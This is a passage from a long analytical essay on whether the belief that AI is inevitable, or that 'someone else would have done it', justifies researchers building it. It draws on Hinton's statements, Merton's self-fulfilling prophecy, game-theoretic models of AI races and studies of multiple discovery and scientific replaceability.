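Yudkowsky and Soares treat the appeal to inevitability as an afterthought. When parents now ask engineers why they are building AI, the engineers answer that otherwise China will. That "isn't what they said when OpenAI began", and Yudkowsky and Soares think that someone who really believed it would at least raise the idea of a treaty. They are right that the argument about China came later, but a version of the claim was there from the start. In May 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other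 than Google to get there first. The email shows that Altman hadn't invented the argument to answer worried parents, though it doesn't show that this was his real motive. Yudkowsky and Soares call their reading of the engineers' motives a guess.

### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and began warning that AI might wipe out humanity. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him telling the *New York Times*, "I console myself with the normal excuse", which was that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He repeated "the standard excuse" to Lazarus the same week, in *The godfather of AI* (2023), and added a second defence, that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain.

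He has kept to both defences since. Days before he collected his Nobel in December 2024, he said he had no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) reports that he returned to the replacement claim a year later, saying that without Newton or Einstein things would have been delayed a lot, but without him perhaps "a week or two".

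The defence from ignorance is fairly good but incomplete. In 2015, Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an advanced AI, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He knew the basic argument eight years before he left Google. He says he had "always kind of ignored" the threat, apparently because it seemed far off. That may have been an honest mistake about timing. But his definition of guilty regret leaves out carelessness, and he wishes he had thought about safety earlier.

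The obvious objection to "a week or two" is that Hinton must be among the least replaceable people in the field. He persisted with neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, when most others had given up on them, so there were few people who could have taken his place. National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) describes his view at the time as close to heresy, and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggests that AI as we know it might not exist without him. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, which broke records in image recognition and set off the commercial boom. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

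Hinton answers that science is collective. He told his interviewer that a large number of people developed AI, and that stories crediting a discovery to one person are "nearly always nonsense". His Nobel lecture gives this some support. His early learning machine grew out of a network invented by his co-laureate John Hopfield, and between 2006 and 2011 students in the laboratories of Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were using the machine. But his answer is much more convincing for 2010 than for 1980, and some people can be hard to replace even when the work is collective.

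He also has conflicting motives, because a low estimate relieves him of blame but takes away credit, and most scientists would rather have the credit. His low estimate is therefore more believable than the same estimate from someone with no reputation to lose.

Even if he is right, "a week or two" does not necessarily mean "no difference worth worrying about". A week is about eight times the delay that the earlier worked example gave for a researcher whom nobody replaced. If a week of preparation lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, as that example assumed for catastrophe in general, then in a world of eight billion people it saves 800,000 lives on average. The true figure could be far smaller, and a week's delay would also postpone the technology's benefits.

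### Four tests

A belief is someone's reason for an act if she would have acted differently without it. Nobody can directly observe what she would have done, but if the belief is an excuse, there should be indirect evidence of that.

If a researcher's belief in inevitability is an excuse, it should tend to appear after she has committed to the work. Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972, and in 2015 he gave the pleasure of discovery as his reason. The claim that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't became prominent in his interviews only when he left Google, so it probably had little to do with why he started. Timing is weaker evidence when the claim appears early, because an excuse that overcomes a researcher's scruples has to come before she starts. A claim that appears late may also be a real reason for staying in the field, even if it wasn't a reason for joining.

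If inevitability is an excuse, people should also invoke it more often when the work is morally charged. Someone who sincerely believes that others would do the work anyway will apply that reasoning to harmless and admirable work too, as MacAskill did when he discounted the lives saved by a charity worker. A researcher who says that others would have caused the harm, but that the cures are her own achievement, is probably making excuses. Hinton is fairly consistent, since he rejects giving one person all the credit as well as all the blame. People in uncontroversial jobs, such as dentists, are rarely asked to justify their choice of work, so a fair test would require interviewers to ask for reasons equally often in both kinds of work.

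If inevitability is someone's reason for the work and not an excuse, she should also reconsider the work when the facts change. Suppose an engineer says she is working only because a rival laboratory would otherwise win, and the rival then shuts down. She probably meant it if she starts looking for another job or presses her employer to slow down, but probably not if she names a new rival within a week, unless there really is one. Her sincerity is easier to judge if she says in advance what would change her mind, as Anthropic did when it promised to delay if it had a clear lead.

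Finally, people tend to apply an excuse only to things they want to do. A researcher can consistently decline replaceable work that she finds dull or unpleasant, because the replacement argument permits an act without requiring it. But if she relies on the argument, she should also accept it from others. Frank Terpil, an arms dealer whom Bandura discusses, supplied torture equipment to Idi Amin and said he felt no more responsible for its use than Dow Chemical's staff did for napalm. Anyone who thinks "someone else would have done it" clears them should be prepared to say whether it also clears Terpil.

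Hinton does worst on this test. He loathed autonomous weapons and, according to Lazarus, left a job in the United States because of State Department funding of AI, though others were surely willing to take the money. In 2024 he said that the major arms suppliers were racing to build such weapons and that no regulation was coming, but he didn't excuse the people building them on those grounds. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that he is also unconvinced by Anthropic's case for carrying on in case China gets there first, and would rather slow everything down. He might reply that he did his own work when the dangers seemed remote, while today's companies can still choose. That is a good reply, but it relies on what he knew at the time rather than on the claim that someone else would have done the work.

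The claim that someone else would have done the work probably consoled Hinton but wasn't his reason for doing it. He more or less said so when he called the claim an excuse.

### When a self-serving reason is sound

A claim of inevitability can serve as an excuse and still be true. Sykes and Matza said explicitly that they were concerned with what a justification did for the delinquent, not whether it was valid. A boy who blames his crimes on a slum neighbourhood may be avoiding blame and also be right about the neighbourhood. Likewise, an engineer who takes a job for the money may be right when he says that someone else would have taken it.

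An engineer's motive for saying she is replaceable affects how much other people can learn from her saying it. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that she is replaceable or not. An engineer with no stake in the answer might say "I'm replaceable" 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, so hearing it from her should raise the outsider's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. An engineer who needs the excuse might say it 90 per cent of the time either way, so hearing it from her should leave the outsider at 50 per cent, with no more reason than before to think she is wrong. The outsider would learn more by finding out who else applied for the job.

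## The view that the belief makes itself true

On a third view, believing that a technology is inevitable helps to bring it about. If enough engineers join a project because they think somebody is bound to build the machine, they will build it, and they can then cite the result as evidence that they were right. People who call the inevitability claim a sound reason and people who call it an excuse both treat it only as a description, which is either accurate or not.

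### A run on a bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of belief in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. As an example, he imagined a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their money. Because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank fails. Merton pointed out that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

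In a bank run, each depositor could truthfully say that the bank would fail whether or not he withdrew his savings, yet the withdrawals together cause the failure. A researcher in a crowded field may be in the same position. She can be right that the technology would arrive about as soon without her, and the reason may be that thousands of others have reasoned the same way.

Merton also described two nations that each believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the stockpiles they build up help to bring about the war. Whoever predicted the war then cites events as proof "that he was right from the very beginning". So when a technology that people called inevitable arrives, its arrival is poor evidence that it was inevitable.

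Better evidence comes from cases where circumstances changed. In Merton's example, white American trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that black workers broke strikes. Merton thought the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because men shut out of most jobs took the ones that employers offered during strikes. He pointed out that black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had let black workers in. The equivalent for a technology would be one that stalled after people stopped expecting it, but it would be hard to show that the loss of belief came first.

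### Missiles and supercomputers

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced the guidance systems of long-range nuclear missiles through several generations of weapons. Missiles grew steadily more accurate for decades. MacKenzie thought this happened because particular people and institutions wanted accuracy and worked for it, even though it looked like the natural course of engineering. Similar instruments developed differently in airliners, because airlines cared more about reliability and cost.

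MacKenzie explained one way such a trend keeps going in his later book, *Knowing Machines* (1996). Some people thought accurate missiles were dangerous, because a missile that can destroy the enemy's missiles makes it tempting to strike first. But MacKenzie wrote that they often felt unable to oppose greater accuracy, because they assumed it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. He described their failure to oppose it as "one factor making it possible".

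Most discussion of the inevitability claim concerns researchers who use it to justify joining a project, but the claim can also silence people who, like those in this example, aren't building anything and would otherwise have objected. Senator Blumenthal's conclusion that a pause in AI was unfeasible may have had that effect. It is hard to say how much the silence mattered in the missile case, since the American and Soviet armed forces both had strong reasons to want accuracy and might have ignored louder opposition.

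MacKenzie's evidence is more direct for supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer used that forecast as his specification. He told MacKenzie he had decided that the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert on microchips told him to expect components about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

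The shared expectation also held designers back. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for over $20 million. So a shared expectation can slow a technology as well as speed it up, and a claim that AGI will come in 2030 could in principle discourage someone from trying to build it by 2028.

MacKenzie argued that where several futures are physically possible, people's expectations help to select one. He added that once a trend is established, some people come to have a stake in continuing it. But he did not think that believing in a technology is enough to produce it. Many confident predictions fail, and he accepted that the material world limits which ones can come true. Even if designers had all agreed on the ETA10, they could not have built it without faster chips.

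### How people could forget a weapon

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes the common reply that nobody can uninvent a technology, even for nuclear weapons, the hardest case. Its argument relies on the distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in *Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today). A designer's judgement about whether a warhead will work is partly tacit, so she has to pass it on to younger colleagues in person.

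MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who designed them that tacit knowledge is crucial to building them. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without successors, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

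The belief that nuclear weapons are permanent can also make itself true. A government that holds this belief has good reason to keep its laboratories open and train new designers, which preserves the knowledge of how to build the weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) therefore treats disarmament as the gradual unmaking of a whole system, including its skills and institutions as well as its warheads.

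The argument shows that the world could make nuclear weapons much slower to rebuild. It doesn't show that they would stay gone, because the physics is in textbooks and anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible. The argument is even weaker for AI, because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly. Running a very large training project probably takes tacit skill, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, losing that skill would delay rebuilding by less and less time.

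### Two games

A simple game shows when a belief about a rival can decide the outcome. Two laboratories each choose whether to build a dangerous technology or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The invented figures below give the value of each result to the laboratory making the choice.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

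This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back only if the other does. Suppose one laboratory believes the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds.

Suppose two laboratories each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 on average and building 2.6, so both build and get 2. If each puts the chance at 70 per cent, holding back is worth 2.8 and building 2.7, so both hold back and get 4. The technology and what the laboratories want are the same in both cases. The laboratories that build will also think their doubts were justified, since each sees the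 other building.

If the value of building alone rises from 3 to 5, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the other laboratory holds back, building is worth 5 and holding back is worth 4. If the other builds, building is worth 2 and holding back is worth 0. Building is therefore the better choice whatever a laboratory believes about its rival, even if it is certain the rival will hold back. Both build and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. To avoid this outcome, the parties have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties or by cutting off supplies.

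There is no sharp line between an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. If building alone is worth 3.5, each laboratory needs to be 80 per cent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. As the value of building alone approaches 4, each needs to be nearly certain. In practice, a small amount of distrust can therefore make an assurance game turn out just like a prisoner's dilemma.

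Beliefs about the technology also matter, because they determine the payoffs. In the first game, if a race were so dangerous that building alongside a rival was worth 0, no better than being left behind, building would offer no protection. Holding back would then be at least as good whatever the other side did. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about the United States. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. The paper argues that, on these assumptions, a race makes war between great powers and loss of control of the AI more likely. This is persuasive if leaders fear the technology as much as they want it. A leader who believes in the military advantage but not the danger is likely to see a prisoner's dilemma.

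In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think that losing control would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear losing control much less than losing the race, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these two cases, a joint pause and a joint race would both be stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake.

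Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, even though two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They expect that room to grow as fear of losing control spreads. Merton mentioned a counterpart to the self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A widely believed forecast that AI will escape human control might be one.

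Researchers and their employers may also face different incentives. An engineer who would gladly stop if her colleagues did is in an assurance game with them. Her company may be in a prisoner's dilemma with its competitors, because it would profit greatly if they stopped and it didn't. "Zero-sum bias", a tendency to see dealings with others as more competitive than they are, is a reason to expect people to mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes part of the appeal of arms-race talk to this bias.

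### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to distinguish the risks of an AI race from the risks of talking about one. They argued that the talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety even if no race is under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the story of a US-China race for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", and that American companies are really racing one another.

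Fairly good evidence suggests that China's government is not racing to build AGI, although some Chinese companies want to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, reports that China's main national AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need to do and would find hard to hide. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Roussel and colleagues cite a roadmap to superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive with more than $53 billion of investment.

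Even if China isn't racing, the American belief that it is could make it start. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if that belief becomes widely accepted. There is some sign of this. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published a plan whose opening line declared a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. One remark is thin evidence, but it resembles MacKenzie's missile case, since in both the people who became discouraged were those who might have slowed development.

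Among American companies, the race story is better described as a self-fulfilling prophecy than as a fiction. Critics sometimes call it both, but it can't fully be both, because a prophecy that has fulfilled itself is no longer fiction. Altman helped to found OpenAI because he wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first. Transformer recounts that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic. Fear of existing developers thus added new ones to the race. Google would have continued its research anyway, but probably with less urgency. Wartime fear of a German bomb similarly hurried the Americans towards theirs.

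Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*, studied how OpenAI talks about the future in 44 texts, including blog posts, testimony and leaked emails. They found that its leaders present the company as both AGI's creator and its gatekeeper, and concluded that the inevitability of AI is "less a statement of fact" than "an object of desire". One of their examples is a 2023 post by Altman and two colleagues, which says that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", partly because costs are falling and the number of developers is growing rapidly. Both trends were real, but OpenAI had done as much as anyone to attract those developers.

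Nieborg and colleagues also argue that a claim of inevitability would require knowing every possible course of action, which nobody can do. That standard is too high, since people can predict many things without listing every alternative. And a study of what a company says cannot show whether its words changed anyone's decision. Their best evidence is about motive. In 2025 OpenAI, which hoped to receive some of the money, told the American government that $175 billion was waiting to go into AI projects and would flow to Chinese-backed ones if the United States didn't attract it. This is the replacement argument applied to money.

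David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, gave a more sympathetic account to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2026. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that the heads of AI companies are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anything can, "and I think that's the mistake". He also listed less flattering motives, including money. He proposes controlling the supply of advanced chips, which every company needs to continue at anything like the present pace. That would work even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it removes the option of building alone and doesn't require anyone to trust anyone else. But governments would have to believe that the race can be stopped, and they are also being told that it can't.

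Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observes that the leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown, sign open letters, and then go back to building more powerful models. He suggests that a future species studying their writings would think them delusional and "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". But both games predict that a laboratory will behave this way if it expects its rivals to keep building. The games differ in what the laboratory would do if its rivals stopped, and calls for a pause reveal little about that.

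### Rivalry without the belief

The main objection to this view is that states and firms compete whatever researchers believe about the future. Several critics of the race story accept this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2018 that talk of a race reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and China announced large ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, called AI competition between the United States and China inevitable for now. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), agrees, although she considers the arms-race framing harmful.

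Much of the objection is right. Better models bring in customers and military contracts, and a company whose staff all stopped believing in AGI would still have competitors trying to take its business. The bank in Merton's story was sound until people doubted it, but the rivalry between the United States and China began before any talk of AGI and would continue without it.

But rivals can compete in many ways, and belief helps determine which they choose. The Cold War would have continued even if missiles had not kept getting more accurate. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. Chan attributes the Chinese developers' priorities partly to constraints on their industry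 and partly to government policy.

The objection becomes stronger as companies spend the money. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres would still need to earn a return on them even if its engineers decided that AGI had never been inevitable. Merton's depositors were in a similar position once the bank had closed, because learning that the rumour had been false would not have got their savings back.

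## Would someone else have done it?

The replacement argument holds only if someone else would have done the work about as soon and about as well. Nobody can rerun history with one scientist missing, so the evidence is indirect. The oldest kind comes from discoveries that several people made independently.

### Discoveries made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone in February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray brought a rival design to the same office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 similar cases. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

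Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, collected more than 260 cases of "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one person. In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), he proposed "that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, discoveries made by only one person need explaining, and the explanation is often that rivals gave up after that person published. Merton's examples included Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left many of his results unpublished. Other scientists rediscovered them without knowing he had found them.

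Lists of discoveries made independently by more than one team make discoverers look more replaceable than they are, because a discovery that nobody made leaves no record. Suppose two teams work independently on the same 1,000 problems, and each team has a 10 per cent chance of solving each one. On average, both teams will solve 10 of the problems, only one team will solve 180, and neither will solve the other 810. A historian could publish an impressive list of the ten double discoveries, even though the chance that one team would have solved a problem in the other's place was only 10 per cent.

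Merton, the leading theorist of multiple discovery, thought that whether a discovery was inevitable depended on how many people worked on it. If funders cut the number far enough, he wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He also pointed out that nobody knows how many competent people have to work on a problem before someone is almost sure to solve it, because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed.

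A better method is to start with a list of inventions and count how many had rivals. Brian Potter did this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), using about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. Somebody else had independently described a workable version or made a serious attempt for 105 inventions, and had succeeded or come close for 72, or 38 per cent of the list.

Potter was surprised that the figures were so high, but they are rather low for anyone relying on the replacement argument, since he found nobody else close to success in the other 62 per cent of cases. Some potential rivals may have stopped, or never started, because the first inventor had already succeeded. But some apparent rivals were followers. Thomas Hancock developed a way to vulcanise rubber, but he apparently began only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Without Goodyear, he would have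 had nothing to copy, so his work is poor evidence that someone else would have invented the process.

For ordinary research the figures are much lower. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies and estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific papers report a discovery that someone else made independently. If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, which Clancy thinks might be realistic for an important idea, that falls to 12 per cent. These rough calculations assume that the annual chance never changes, but they explain why famous discoveries have several claimants more often than obscure ones do.

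Clancy thinks the discoveries least likely to be made by someone else are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Neural networks in 1980 fit that description well, which counts against Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the field would have lost only a week or two without him. But several people independently found backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 thesis, though few people noticed the thesis for a decade. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, a year before Hinton's famous paper on it with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Merton observed that scientists often overlook a discovery until someone makes it again, so Hinton may have mattered less for finding the method than for getting people to use it.

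Companies and governments can all see today that AGI would be important, and many people are working on it. The claim that someone else would do the work is therefore much stronger for a researcher who joins now than it was for Hinton.

### Scientists who lose the race

The best measurements of how close rivals are come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before a journal will publish a new structure, scientists must upload it to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive's dates to find teams that had uploaded a structure of the same or a very similar protein before a rival's was published. The losing team had finished without seeing the winner's result, so it would almost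 certainly have been first without the winner.

In one of these races, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded nearly the same structure a week later. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. If the Irvine team had dropped the project, a nearly identical structure would still have come out nine weeks later.

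Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5 per cent of all projects. For those projects, the claim that someone else would have done the work is about as well supported as it could be. For the other 95 per cent, no rival had finished by the time the structure came out. But a rival might have been a year behind, or have started later, so the share of projects that someone else would have completed within a decade must be higher than 5 per cent.

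The scientists thought their rivals were much closer than they were. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that they had just submitted a paper and to estimate the chance that somebody would beat them to publication. On average they said 27 per cent, when the true figure was about 3 per cent. They also expected the loser to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, but the real penalty was 21 per cent. Their estimates were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared them only with the projects most like the imaginary one.

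This finding is the most useful one for judging what researchers say about rivals. Experienced scientists overestimated a risk in their own field about ninefold, even though they had no dangerous technology to justify. Structural biologists are secretive, which may have led them to imagine competitors they couldn't see. AI companies are secretive too, and their staff also have reasons to want the rival to be real. But AI companies have a few large competitors whose products anyone can try, so their staff may judge how close their rivals are better than a biologist can judge an unknown laboratory.

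Fear of rivals can also lead scientists to rush their work. In Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, which gives scientists a reason to hurry. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their protein structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that the structures were of significantly lower quality. This complicates the participation argument, since a careful researcher who joins a race because it will go on without her gives everyone else another rival to fear and faces the same pressure to hurry.

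### When a leading scientist dies

Lists and races show whether someone else was doing the same work, but not what happens to a field when an important person disappears from it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the small research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active, with similar areas whose leading scientist survived.

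After the death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the area than they otherwise would have, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Because there were many more of these outsiders, their extra papers fully made up for the loss within five years. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Research grants followed much the same pattern.

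Even a star scientist is replaceable, then, if we count only papers. But the newcomers, most of whom came from other areas, did different work. They took on the area's central questions but drew on newer research and on sources from outside it, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star. Some of the new work was very good, and the number of outsiders' papers ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent.

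Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been keeping rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that award federal grants for medical research, and only three edited journals. More likely, outsiders had not wanted to challenge a famous scientist in her own field.

These results support only the weaker claim that someone else will do something in the same area, perhaps something better. The argument that "someone else will do it" assumes the successor will do about the same work, with about the same harm, but these successors did different work. With a dangerous technology, a new person might find a safer method, or a faster one that the departing expert had dismissed. A famous researcher who leaves to slow the technology down might speed it up, if her presence had discouraged people with better ideas.

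Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields that need very expensive equipment, such as particle physics. Frontier AI is also such a field. An outsider with a new way to train a very large model may need a billion dollars of computing, far more than the laboratory and grant needed to pursue a good idea in cell biology. If few people can get that much computing, newcomers will be slower to fill the gap.

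### Technologies that people turned down

Even if individual scientists are replaceable, a society may still leave a technology alone. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, collects examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It describes these as cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others.

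AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, with very rough estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to cool it) | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
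| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Boards get more blame for harm they approve than for harm from delay |

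The group chose these cases because somebody resisted, so the list can't show how often resistance works. Nuclear power, one of the three technologies, still supplies most of France's electricity even though Italy and Germany gave it up. The people who refused also had little to gain from agreeing. An ethics board doesn't share in the trillions that a faster vaccine might save, whereas a company that built AGI would expect to keep a good part of the profits.

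Still, the cases refute Andy Grove's view that whatever can be done will be done, at least if "will be done" means within fifty years. Geoengineering has been an open proposal since 1974, and a single large country could probably afford it. But in all three cases the decision belonged to voters, governments or official boards, or to a whole community of scientists, so the cases are good evidence that groups can stop a technology but weak evidence that any one researcher can. An engineer who refused to design a reactor in 1970, for example, would have changed very little.

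### Whether and when

The time a replacement takes to arrive varies widely. The delay would have been hours for Gray's telephone patent and nine weeks for Leiden's enzyme. For Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current, it was 46 years. Cavendish found the law in 1781 but didn't publish it, and Georg Ohm, who knew nothing of this, published it in 1827. The case fits Merton's theory, since someone else did make the discovery, but the delay was longer than most scientific careers.

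Merton thought that other people would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them to replace one genius. Hinton similarly said that physics would have lost a lot of time without Newton or Einstein. Newton's calculus is a poor example of this, because Gottfried Leibniz developed it independently and published first. But nobody had a complete version of general relativity that didn't rely on Einstein's ideas, so that theory might well have been delayed for a long time.

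Delays also grow when scientists lose contact with one another. Clancy writes that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Iron Curtain fell, he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Clancy also cites research showing that when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the enemy side, the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. If someone else would simply have made each discovery next, the two sides should have kept finding much the same things.

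AI companies hire one another's staff, read many of the same papers and study one another's products. If one of them stopped, another would probably reach the same point within months, as long as the others kept going. But some rivals are close behind partly because they copy the leader, as Hancock copied Goodyear. A company that is six months behind for this reason might have taken years longer to reach the same point if the leader had never started. Rivals' closeness today is therefore good evidence about what would happen if a company left now, but much weaker evidence that its founders were right to join.

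### What employers will pay

Employers have money at stake when they judge how replaceable someone is. In the summer of 2025, Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman said it had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The *New York Times* reported Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years, after he turned down half as much. Meta would have had little reason to pay that if it could soon have hired someone equally good for an ordinary salary.

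Yet a company can justify paying this much for a researcher who has only a very small effect on the technology. Deitke's package was about $62.5 million a year, while Meta expected to spend at least $66 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. A researcher who made that spending 0.1 per cent more productive would have been worth the money. If he made the whole field 0.1 per cent faster, a technology five years away would arrive less than two days sooner.

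Some of what companies pay for researchers also reflects competition between them. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, it strengthens itself and weakens a rival, and it may be willing to pay for both. The hire may hardly change when anyone builds AGI. So a researcher can be nearly irreplaceable to her employer and still be right that the technology would come almost as soon without her.

The offers therefore weaken the replacement argument, though less than they first appear to. Two days is still several times the delay in the earlier worked example for an ordinary researcher, and a company may expect the person it hires to be worth far more than her salary. But few people received these offers, and for most of the thousands who work at these companies, the next candidate is probably nearly as good.

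### When AI does the research

A researcher who leaves may increasingly be replaced by an AI system. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of task they can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven previously, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

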